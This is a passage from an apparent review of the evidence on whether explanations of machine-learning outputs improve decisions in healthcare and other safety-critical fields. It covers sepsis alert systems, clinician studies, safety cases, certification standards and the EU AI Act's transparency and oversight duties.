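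Validation also can't show a doctor whether the model is right about a particular patient. A model that is right for 95% of patients in every hospital is still wrong for one in 20, and she doesn't know whether her patient is one of them. Ghassemi and colleagues could reply that she can't learn this from current explanations either, and that an unreliable warning may be worse than none. The results of Labarta and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates would give better warnings, although they too can fail when the model relies on a shortcut.

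Rudin's readable models avoid the objection for tables of patient data, because they need no separate explanation. They help much less with X-rays, which make up most of Ghassemi and colleagues' examples.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, defend explanations on other grounds. They point out that clinicians use explanations to talk with patients and to justify decisions to colleagues, and suggest designing and testing them for these purposes. Better communication may well be valuable, but if a heatmap can't show that a diagnosis is right, a doctor who uses it to justify the diagnosis could persuade a colleague to accept an error.

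### What vignettes and lay participants leave out

At least 62% of the saliency-map studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the relevant field. A layperson who can't tell two similar birds apart can't independently check a model that can. Experts can draw on their own knowledge, so they may notice errors that laypeople accept, but they may also have less patience for explanations of what they already know. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their average covers many different tasks and can't show how experts respond to explanations in particular.

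Experiments with real clinicians still simplify their work. Sivaraman and colleagues object that most such experiments treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting one output. In practice, a doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or respond to doubtful advice by ordering another test. For example, if a model wrongly suggests heart failure, the doctor may order an ultrasound scan of the heart. An experiment that records only a diagnosis may count an error that the scan would have corrected, and so overstate the harm of wrong advice.

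They can also understate it. A clinician reading a vignette has no other patients waiting, and nobody interrupts her. In the X-ray experiment with boxes and prototypes, physicians spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice. On a busy night shift, a radiologist may spend less time and skip the explanation. But real patients give her a reason to be careful that a vignette does not. In the same experiment, 54 of the 274 people who started failed simple attention checks, and the researchers excluded them. Without a comparison with real shifts, nobody can say which effect is larger.

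Sivaraman and colleagues recommend making the tasks more realistic. In radiology, for example, participants could write a free-text report, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. The timing of the advice also matters, because a second opinion that a doctor would consider in an experiment is useless if the hospital's software displays it after she has ordered the treatment.

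Wrong advice is also much more common in these experiments than it should be in a hospital. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model gave the advice in half of the vignettes that included any. People who see an error every few cases may keep checking the advice, but they might stop after 100 correct outputs in a row. Researchers could make errors as rare as they are in practice, but they would need a far larger experiment. If 2% of the advice is wrong, 1,000 readings contain only 20 chances to observe overreliance.

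## Evidence from systems in use

Far more of a model's rare errors occur in daily hospital use than in an experiment with 1,000 readings. But hospitals install models to treat patients, so their records seldom include staff who received the same advice without an explanation. The best-documented case is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which warns staff in American hospitals of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and is often fatal.

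### The reasons TREWS gave for an alert

TREWS estimates each patient's risk from the electronic health record and marks the patient there when the risk is high. A doctor can open the alert and then confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe what she saw. The page listed the measurements in the model with this patient's values, and a star marked the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaced one value at a time with the population average and ranked the measurements by the size of the change in risk:

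importance of measurement i = | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to the average) |

The ranking uses only the size of the change, so a star could presumably also mark a reading that lowered the risk. Replacing one value at a time can miss causes that overlap. Suppose a model gives a high risk whenever lactate or creatinine, a sign of kidney damage, is abnormal. If both are abnormal, replacing only one doesn't change the risk, so neither gets a star, although together they caused the alert.

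Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. Most could not say how its logic differed from that of the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed it also compared readings with fixed thresholds. They did not think understanding the logic of a single alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore the starred features. Their trust came from watching the system work, recommendations from colleagues and studies that had tested it.

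Clinicians relied on seeing the patient to check an alert. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ damage, so a doctor at the bedside usually had something to verify. The timing of the alert made it easier to check without an explanation, whereas in the maze experiments it was explanations that made answers easier to check.

The 20 interviewees were regular users at one hospital describing their own habits, and a starred reading may have influenced some of them without their noticing. Still, the interviews give little reason to think the stars mattered much.

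### Fewer deaths after a prompt response

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report that it detected 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 of the patients with sepsis. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies a death rate of roughly 14.3%, compared with 17.6% for the others.

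Nobody assigned the prompt responses at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. An invented example shows how this could produce a gap in deaths even if confirming an alert had no effect:

| Symptoms | Patients | Death rate | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 12% | 480 | 120 |
| Unclear | 400 | 24% | 160 | 240 |

Of the 640 patients with prompt confirmation, 96 (15%) die, compared with 72 (20%) of the other 360. This five-point difference arises only because doctors confirm clear cases more readily. Doctors at the five hospitals did dismiss more alerts when a patient with sepsis lacked the key symptoms, and also during evening and night shifts. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for anything missing from the records, such as a doctor's impression of the patient.

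Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, we couldn't tell from this comparison whether the explanation helped. Every doctor who opened an alert saw the same starred list. Doctors could also order treatment from that page, and the hospitals had trained their staff and recruited respected clinicians to support the system. The doctors of some patients without prompt confirmation may never have opened the page, so the doctors who saw the explanation were largely the same ones who responded to the alert.

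### Other sepsis alerts

A sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, did much worse. In a test on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive results were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

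The starred list is only one possible reason for the better response to TREWS. According to the commentary, the systems also differed in training data, target definition and hospital support, and the involvement of clinicians in the design of TREWS was a major factor. Staff also have more reason to respond to a more accurate alert.

An explanation might have helped to reveal a fault in the Epic model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It had learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Researchers found this by restricting the data, without needing an explanation. But a doctor who saw "blood culture ordered" at the top of an alert's list of reasons could realise that the alert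 only repeats what she or a colleague already suspects.

Only three of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured the effects of a sepsis alert in real care, and one of these was the TREWS study. Another was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to an alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Random assignment makes this better evidence that an alert speeds up treatment. But the trial compared an alert with no alert, so it does not isolate the effect of an explanation either.

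### What device records contain about explanations

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a commercial sepsis monitor derived from TREWS. The FDA (2026) summary relies on a study of how well the device detected sepsis in 7,732 hospital visits. The trade publication Medical Device Network instead attributes the clearance to the study of deaths.

The device flagged 185 of 233 visits with sepsis within the required time, or 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 84.6). It missed the goal set by its manufacturer, Bayesian Health, that the lower end of this interval exceed 80%, but the FDA cleared it based on its overall performance. Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. This percentage is not directly comparable to the 38% that clinicians confirmed in the earlier hospital study, because it includes repeated flags for the same patient and counts flags too far from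 the onset of sepsis as wrong.

Each flag comes with a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to it. Bayesian Health tested whether users could understand and operate the device, and how measurement errors and missing data changed its performance. The FDA summary reports no test of whether each flag depended on the listed factors. The explanation also can't help with the 48 patients whose sepsis the device did not flag in time, because they had no timely flag to explain.

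The manufacturer of an earlier sepsis device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, did test the device's explanations, which use SHAP. According to a digest of the FDA file by the consultancy Innolitics, the manufacturer measured how well the SHAP values could be reproduced, using a correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement. The ten most important features all scored above 0.90, and the others scored above 0.75 except for temperature, which scored above 0.5. The device passed this test, which measures whether the explanations are stable but not whether they are faithful to the model.

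When FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, it set the conditions for similar devices and named overreliance as a risk to patients. Its listed safeguards against this risk are user testing, labelling, and on-screen information for interpreting the output. The on-screen information describes, for example, the patients in the validation study and the situations in which the device may perform poorly. FDA does not require reasons for each output.

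Manufacturers must also monitor their devices after release and look for the causes of any change in performance. The order does not require them to record the explanation a clinician saw. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and the hospital has stored only the alert, an investigator can't establish whether a misleading list of factors contributed. A lack of incident reports that list an explanation as a cause would therefore be weak evidence that explanations are harmless.

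Cleveland Clinic had installed Bayesian Health's sepsis monitoring software in 13 hospitals by September 2025 and says its pilot showed the potential for earlier detection and quicker treatment (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Bayesian Health (Healthcare Brew, *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*), so an independent evaluation would carry more weight.

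### Explanations in lending, insurance and content moderation

Outside medicine, interviews provide more evidence about who uses explanations than about whether those explanations improve decisions. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them or hoped to.

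Engineers were the main users. They looked at explanations of single outputs to find faults before release, and few organisations showed explanations to the people affected. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples:

| Model's purpose | Who received the explanation | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Risk analysts | Completeness |
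| Malicious reviews | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Smile detection | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Sentiment analysis | Engineers | A distance measure |
| Access to Medicare | Engineers | A distance measure |
| Object detection | Engineers | A distance measure |

None of these criteria measures how often decisions are wrong. Completeness, for example, requires only that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as SHAP values always do. A loan officer could receive a complete explanation for every applicant and still approve as many loans that end in default as without the explanations.

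The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Some explanations take too long to compute while a customer waits, and some could leak private training data. Explanations also often contradicted what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a shortcut. Many organisations treated the experts' view as correct and tried to reduce the disagreement. This is sensible if they repair the model, but not if they choose whichever explanation method agrees best with the experts.

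Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. Even among them, one researcher said that managers had promoted explainability heavily, and in some organisations it became a formality.

More recent interviews found even less use. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports on engineers who build news recommendation systems. No organisation explicitly said that it used explanation algorithms, though three had internal dashboards for monitoring changes to their systems. Some engineers looked for faults by picking a few users and checking their recommendations by hand. One interviewee thought that colleagues probably used feature attribution for debugging but did not know how much. The stakes are lower in news recommendation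 than in banks or hospitals, so these habits may not carry over.

### A trial of the explanation itself

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers would have to give two groups of staff the same model with the same alert threshold, and show the explanation to only one group. For TREWS, both groups could see the list of measurements, but only one would see the stars. If only one group saw the list, a benefit might come from having the laboratory results on one page. Withholding the stars would be easier to justify ethically than withholding the alert, because nobody knows whether the stars help.

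Assigning individual patients at random would cause a problem, since a doctor who learns from the stars on one patient may apply the lesson to the next patient without them. Researchers could assign whole wards instead, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 101 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs twice as many patients.

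The trial's main outcome should be harm, such as death or lasting organ damage. Time to antibiotics would be a poor substitute, because an explanation that led doctors to treat everyone would speed up treatment while giving many patients drugs they didn't need. The trial should also count unnecessary treatment. The experts who decide afterwards which patients had sepsis should not know who saw the stars.

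Deaths require a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between death rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients per group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the stars reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 15% to 14%, the trial would need about 19,400 patients per group to detect the difference, before any allowance for wards. That is about 38,900 in total, more than five times the number that Adams and colleagues studied. Detecting a reduction of 3.3 percentage points, the benefit reported for prompt use of the whole system, would take only about 1,900 patients per group, but the stars alone are unlikely to achieve that much.

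Even a trial of this size could provide little evidence about rare faults. If a shortcut made one alert in 1,000 dangerously misleading, the 31,591 TREWS alerts would contain about 32 such cases, or 16 per group. If doctors followed 12 of the 16 without stars and 8 of the 16 with them, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to pool data from several hospital systems, or combine the trial with vignettes that contain planted faults.

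A bedside trial would also not measure the use that Bhatt and colleagues found most common. A company could test that use by randomly giving some development teams explanation tools, having the others spend the same time on ordinary testing, and then counting the serious faults that remain in each team's finished model.

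## What certifiers, standards and laws accept as evidence

Certifiers usually have to decide whether a system may go into use before anyone has tested it in a trial with tens of thousands of patients. Certification means that an independent body checks a product, or the company that makes it, against a standard. Fresz and colleagues describe a settled procedure for ordinary safety electronics under IEC 61508, the general standard, and ISO 26262, its version for cars. Manufacturers identify situations that could injure someone and rate how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous situations, they must take extra steps to prevent design mistakes and show that the probability of random faults stays below a permitted limit. It is not obvious where a heatmap would fit into these steps.

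### What 15 experts expect

From January to March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who worked on XAI, certification or both. Several had used explanations successfully during development, for example to find errors in an image model or bias in a text model. Others had failed because users found the explanations too complex, or because nobody understood the field well enough to judge them. One interviewee's tools could not detect patterns in a signal's frequency, which would matter for a wheel bearing whose damage shows up as a particular vibration.

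The interviewees expected explanations to be less useful in certification. Two of them pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. A manufacturer could unknowingly misrepresent a model by submitting SHAP values. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which current methods hardly allow, or certifiers would have to learn enough about XAI to examine how the explanations were produced.

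Another interviewee said ordinary software testing assumes that a test on a single case stands for a whole class of similar cases, and that a competent programmer doesn't make completely unpredictable mistakes. Neither assumption holds for a learned model, because nobody knows which inputs it treats alike and nobody wrote its rules. Almost all the interviewees also thought that explainability can't really be measured, or can be measured only through user studies, so a standard could not easily set a threshold for it.

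Fresz and colleagues summarise how much influence each interviewee expected XAI to have on certification:

| Expected influence | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

The three most sceptical preferred readable models, formal verification or methods with guarantees. Most of the others argued that certification exists to keep systems with harmful defects out of use, so a tool that finds defects should be part of it, alongside tests, formal proofs and human inspectors. They disagreed largely about whether certifiers should accept partial evidence, since hardly anyone thought an explanation could show that a model is safe.

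The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and were all known for work on related topics. All five who were actively researching XAI expected at least a medium influence, compared with four of the other ten. They may know the methods better or have more invested in them. Fresz and colleagues doubt that more interviews with similarly informed people would change the findings, but people with other backgrounds might answer differently. The interviews also record opinions rather than cases in which an explanation changed a certifier's decision.

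### Where an explanation enters a safety case

In many industries, developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. A heatmap could be evidence for the claim that a network uses the lung area of an image. The developer would still need an argument that using this area makes a dangerous error less likely.

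Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline for this part of a safety case. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable for its intended context. The developer supports it with three narrower claims:

- **Right method:** the explanation gives the kind of information people need and is faithful enough to the model.
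- **Right context:** it reaches the right people at the right time and place.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the outline to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Alongside each diagnosis, doctors see the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli call the method faithful because the map is part of the system rather than an approximation made afterwards.

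This argument is sound for the link between the two networks. If the map shows fluid where the scan has none, a doctor can see that the diagnosis is based on a mistake. But she can't see why the first network drew the fluid, or why the second gave a wrong diagnosis from a correct map. The outline's final claim is only that the system is interpretable, so the safety case needs separate evidence that doctors who see the map catch more errors.

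### A safety claim for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety case for a model that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore a timely prediction.

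One of their claims is that the model has a "valid clinical association", meaning that medical evidence supports the link between its output and the patient's condition. They argue for it in four steps:

1. They use DeepLIFT to compare the network's activity for each patient with its activity for a reference input, which has the lowest recorded value of every feature. The method assigns the difference to the features, and the researchers average the results over the whole dataset.
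2. The most important features are the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, sex and age score close to zero.
3. They compare this ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with the views of clinicians, and find that it fits.
4. They conclude that the association is valid. Together with evidence of robustness, this supports the claim that the model is clinically valid, which in turn supports the claim that it meets the safety requirement.

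The first step has three weaknesses. Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT for its general advantages, such as coping with sudden changes in a network's gradient, but they report no test of whether its explanations are faithful to this network. Ward and Habli's outline would have required evidence of that faithfulness. The reference input is also an unrealistic patient, and a different one could change the ranking of features. Finally, averaging over all patients can hide a feature that misleads the model about a few of them.

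The comparison with the checklist has another problem. Staff choose the ventilator mode, and they may change it because they think the patient is improving. The network's output could then reflect their judgement, much as the Epic sepsis model's did. A clinician reviewing the ranking might not notice this, because ventilator mode would seem a sensible feature.

The counterfactuals in the same safety case strengthen this suspicion. For one patient, the network's output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A search program found three altered versions of her record that brought the output below 0.5. All three changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial, a test of whether a patient can breathe with little or no help. Staff who have just seen a patient pass this test need a prediction less.

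Jia and colleagues use these counterfactuals as evidence of robustness because each one changed at least five of the 25 features. But it would take a formal proof, not a search that returns three examples, to show that no smaller change could alter the model's output. Jia and colleagues accept that one patient is too few to show robustness in general.

### How an explanation influenced the training data

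Jia and colleagues also used an explanation to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, so the model could learn the same mistake. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient who needed to stay on the ventilator. Only the network trained without the reintubated patients classified this test patient correctly.

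To find out which training patients had influenced the wrong prediction, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test case would change if a training case z counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the network's error on a case, ∇L is the slope of that error as the network's parameters change, and H describes how the training error curves. For a network with one parameter, slopes of 0.2 and 0.1 and a curvature of 2 give −0.2 × 0.1 / 2 = −0.01. The negative sign means giving z more weight would reduce the error on the test case.

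Of the 15 training patients who most increased the error, three had needed the tube again. Among the most influential patients who had needed it again, more worsened the prediction than improved it, so Jia and colleagues left out all such patients. The medical reason for excluding them is plausible, but the explanation adds little support. If a fifth of the training patients had needed the tube again, chance alone would put about three of them in a group of 15. The analysis also covers only one test patient, chosen because the two networks disagreed about her.

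The main claims in the safety case have very different amounts of support:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this safety case | Open |
| The choice of algorithm weighs accuracy against explainability | Comparison of six types of model | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training patients | Partly supported |
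| The software works correctly | None in this safety case | Open |
| The model performs well | Area under the curve of 0.923 | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The clinical association is valid | Feature importance, checklist and clinicians | Supported, according to Jia and colleagues |

The network's area under the curve was well above those of logistic regression (0.827) and a decision tree (0.808), which is the argument for accepting an opaque model here. However, the comparison did not include an additive model, a type that performed nearly as well as opaque models on other tabular medical datasets.

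Jia and colleagues say their evidence is not enough to justify using the model on patients, and regulators will often want clinical trials as well. The safety case is useful partly because it shows where the evidence is weak. A regulator can see that the robustness claim rests on one patient, which would not be clear from a general statement that the model is "explainable".

### Requirements and recommendations in the standards

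ISO standards use "shall" for requirements a product must meet to conform and "should" for recommendations. The distinction matters for ISO 21448, which deals with the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. It covers harm that occurs without anything breaking, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion in their tests. For example, a carmaker might reject a pedestrian detector if more than 1% of its correct detections depend mainly on the background. But the engineers would have to choose the threshold and the explanation method. In the tests with planted faults, heatmaps often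 highlighted a tag that the network ignored, so a strict criterion could fail a sound detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe. An explanation can be part of that evidence, but the developer still has to justify using it to support a particular claim.

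Aviation has detailed proposals but no finished rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that they cover explainability, robustness and human oversight, and classify systems by how much authority they have. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

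In its 2024 concept paper, a guidance document, EASA asks for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produced its result, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the needs of engineers, certifiers and investigators from those of crews and other users during operation. AVweb reports that a new version, published in June 2026, also covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. When no user is present, only engineers and investigators could use an explanation.

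In England's National Health Service (NHS), two standards govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, which records possible harms and the measures against them, and a clinical safety case. Both standards predate the current wave of medical AI and do not specify what form evidence about a model's reasoning should take.

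Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill this gap. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, so the proposal is not NHS policy. It would add explanations to the existing documents at five points:

1. When developers look for hazards, they examine which features the model relies on overall.
2. When they test the model, they check explanations of single outputs against clinical reasoning.
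3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case records how developers dealt with the risks they found.
5. After release, the organisation checks whether the explanations change over time.

In Gigiu's simulated example, averaged SHAP values show that a sepsis model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers enter this in the hazard log as a risk of missing unusual cases, then add data and retrain the model. The new SHAP values look more balanced, and the developers add them to the safety case. The example doesn't show that the model became safer, because it gives no count of missed sepsis cases before and after retraining.

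Gigiu says that explanations should support other safety tests, not replace them, and that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service. Its legal mapping cites Articles 61 and 62 of the EU's AI Act for monitoring AI systems after release, but those numbers come from an early draft. In the adopted Act, Article 72 covers monitoring and Article 73 covers reporting serious incidents.

Certifiers have also begun to write their own criteria. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing and certification company, worked with research institutes on an audit catalogue for AI in safety-critical uses. Its three pillars are secure software development, functional reliability, and ethics and data protection. Explanations could provide evidence under any of these but are not a separate pillar.

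### The SAFEXPLAIN project

SAFEXPLAIN, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from October 2022 to September 2025, was the most direct European attempt to use explanations to make deep learning certifiable. *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, in the research database CORDIS, describes the partners' plan to adapt the safety process, the software and the computer platform together, because existing safety standards were written for software with fixed, testable behaviour.

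In practice, much of the explanation concerned whether to trust a prediction, not the reasons behind it. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, which covers the project's first 18 months, the partners developed checks for three situations:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears before a system trained to identify only people.
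- The input looks familiar, but the model still can't make a trustworthy prediction from it.
- The input contains too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

These checks resemble the runtime monitors and uncertainty estimates used to flag doubtful outputs. The partners combined the checks with different safety designs, depending on whether the model only supplies information, intervenes in safety management or carries out the safety function itself. They also drew up a process for developing the learned software, from choosing the training data to operating the software.

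The project had one demonstrator each for the space, car and rail industries. In the space case, a model identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation so that another spacecraft can dock with it. The model influences the manoeuvre but doesn't control it alone, and the platform monitors for faulty sensors and changes in the data, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The car case concerns assisted braking, and the rail case concerns detecting anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment.

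HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), a project webinar announcement, calls the versions shown in June 2025 "toy examples". The partners planned to release full demonstrators that September. Also that month, the safety company exida published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which describes how the systems should behave in different situations in each industry.

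None of these accounts reports a certified demonstrator. The project planned reviews by exida's certification experts and by outside specialists, and according to CORDIS, relevant organisations had assessed the development process positively by March 2024. Such a review is useful, but it approves only the process. A certifier would still have to examine a finished braking or docking system, along with evidence that its checks catch enough of the model's errors.

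### Interpretable output and human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. One of its two high-risk groups covers uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, asylum decisions, student assessment and emergency patient triage. The other is products, or safety components of products, that need outside approval under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Cars and aircraft follow separate legislation, in which the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA's proposal responds to that obligation.

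Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to make those systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

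Article 13 uses the words "where applicable" and doesn't require SHAP, a heatmap or any other particular method. A hospital might be able to interpret a risk score properly if it knows how often patients with that score deteriorate and for which patients the model performs poorly. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the interviewees' doubts about measuring explainability apply to this article.

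Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. To the extent that it is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to overreliance;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available;
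- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Explanations contribute most obviously to the third point, but they can work against the second, since some increased overreliance in experiments. Adding a heatmap therefore does not show that oversight is effective, and a provider would do better to test whether users reject wrong outputs. Wiggerthale and Reich claim that their R4VR framework helps with compliance. Its referral of doubtful images to a person probably helps more in meeting Article 14 than its heatmaps do.

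For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

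A loan applicant refused because of a credit score would normally qualify for an explanation. The bank might have to tell her that the score decided the outcome and that her existing debts were the main reason. It doesn't have to hand over the model, but it has to know what the score depended on to name the main reason truthfully. An unfaithful explanation could leave her contesting the wrong thing.

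The right has several exceptions:

- It does not cover the systems that Annex III lists for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right further.
- It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The article also leaves out high-risk products not listed in Annex III. A patient could therefore use it to ask for an explanation if a listed triage system gave her low priority in an emergency, but generally not if a diagnostic device misread her scan.

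Data protection law can fill part of this gap. Ward and Habli note that scholars disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people subject to certain automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not help when a doctor or loan officer makes the final decision.

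An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision, so it can't prevent the first mistake. It can lead to a correction for one person, and a series of complaints might reveal a fault in the model.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Mandarà and Gogni write in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the Commission wanted the duties to begin only after it had confirmed that supporting measures, such as technical standards, were available. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates.

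The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. These dates had not changed as of early October 2026.

Under Article 111, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private bank could therefore keep using an opaque credit model that was on the market before December 2027 without meeting Article 13, as long as the design does not change significantly.
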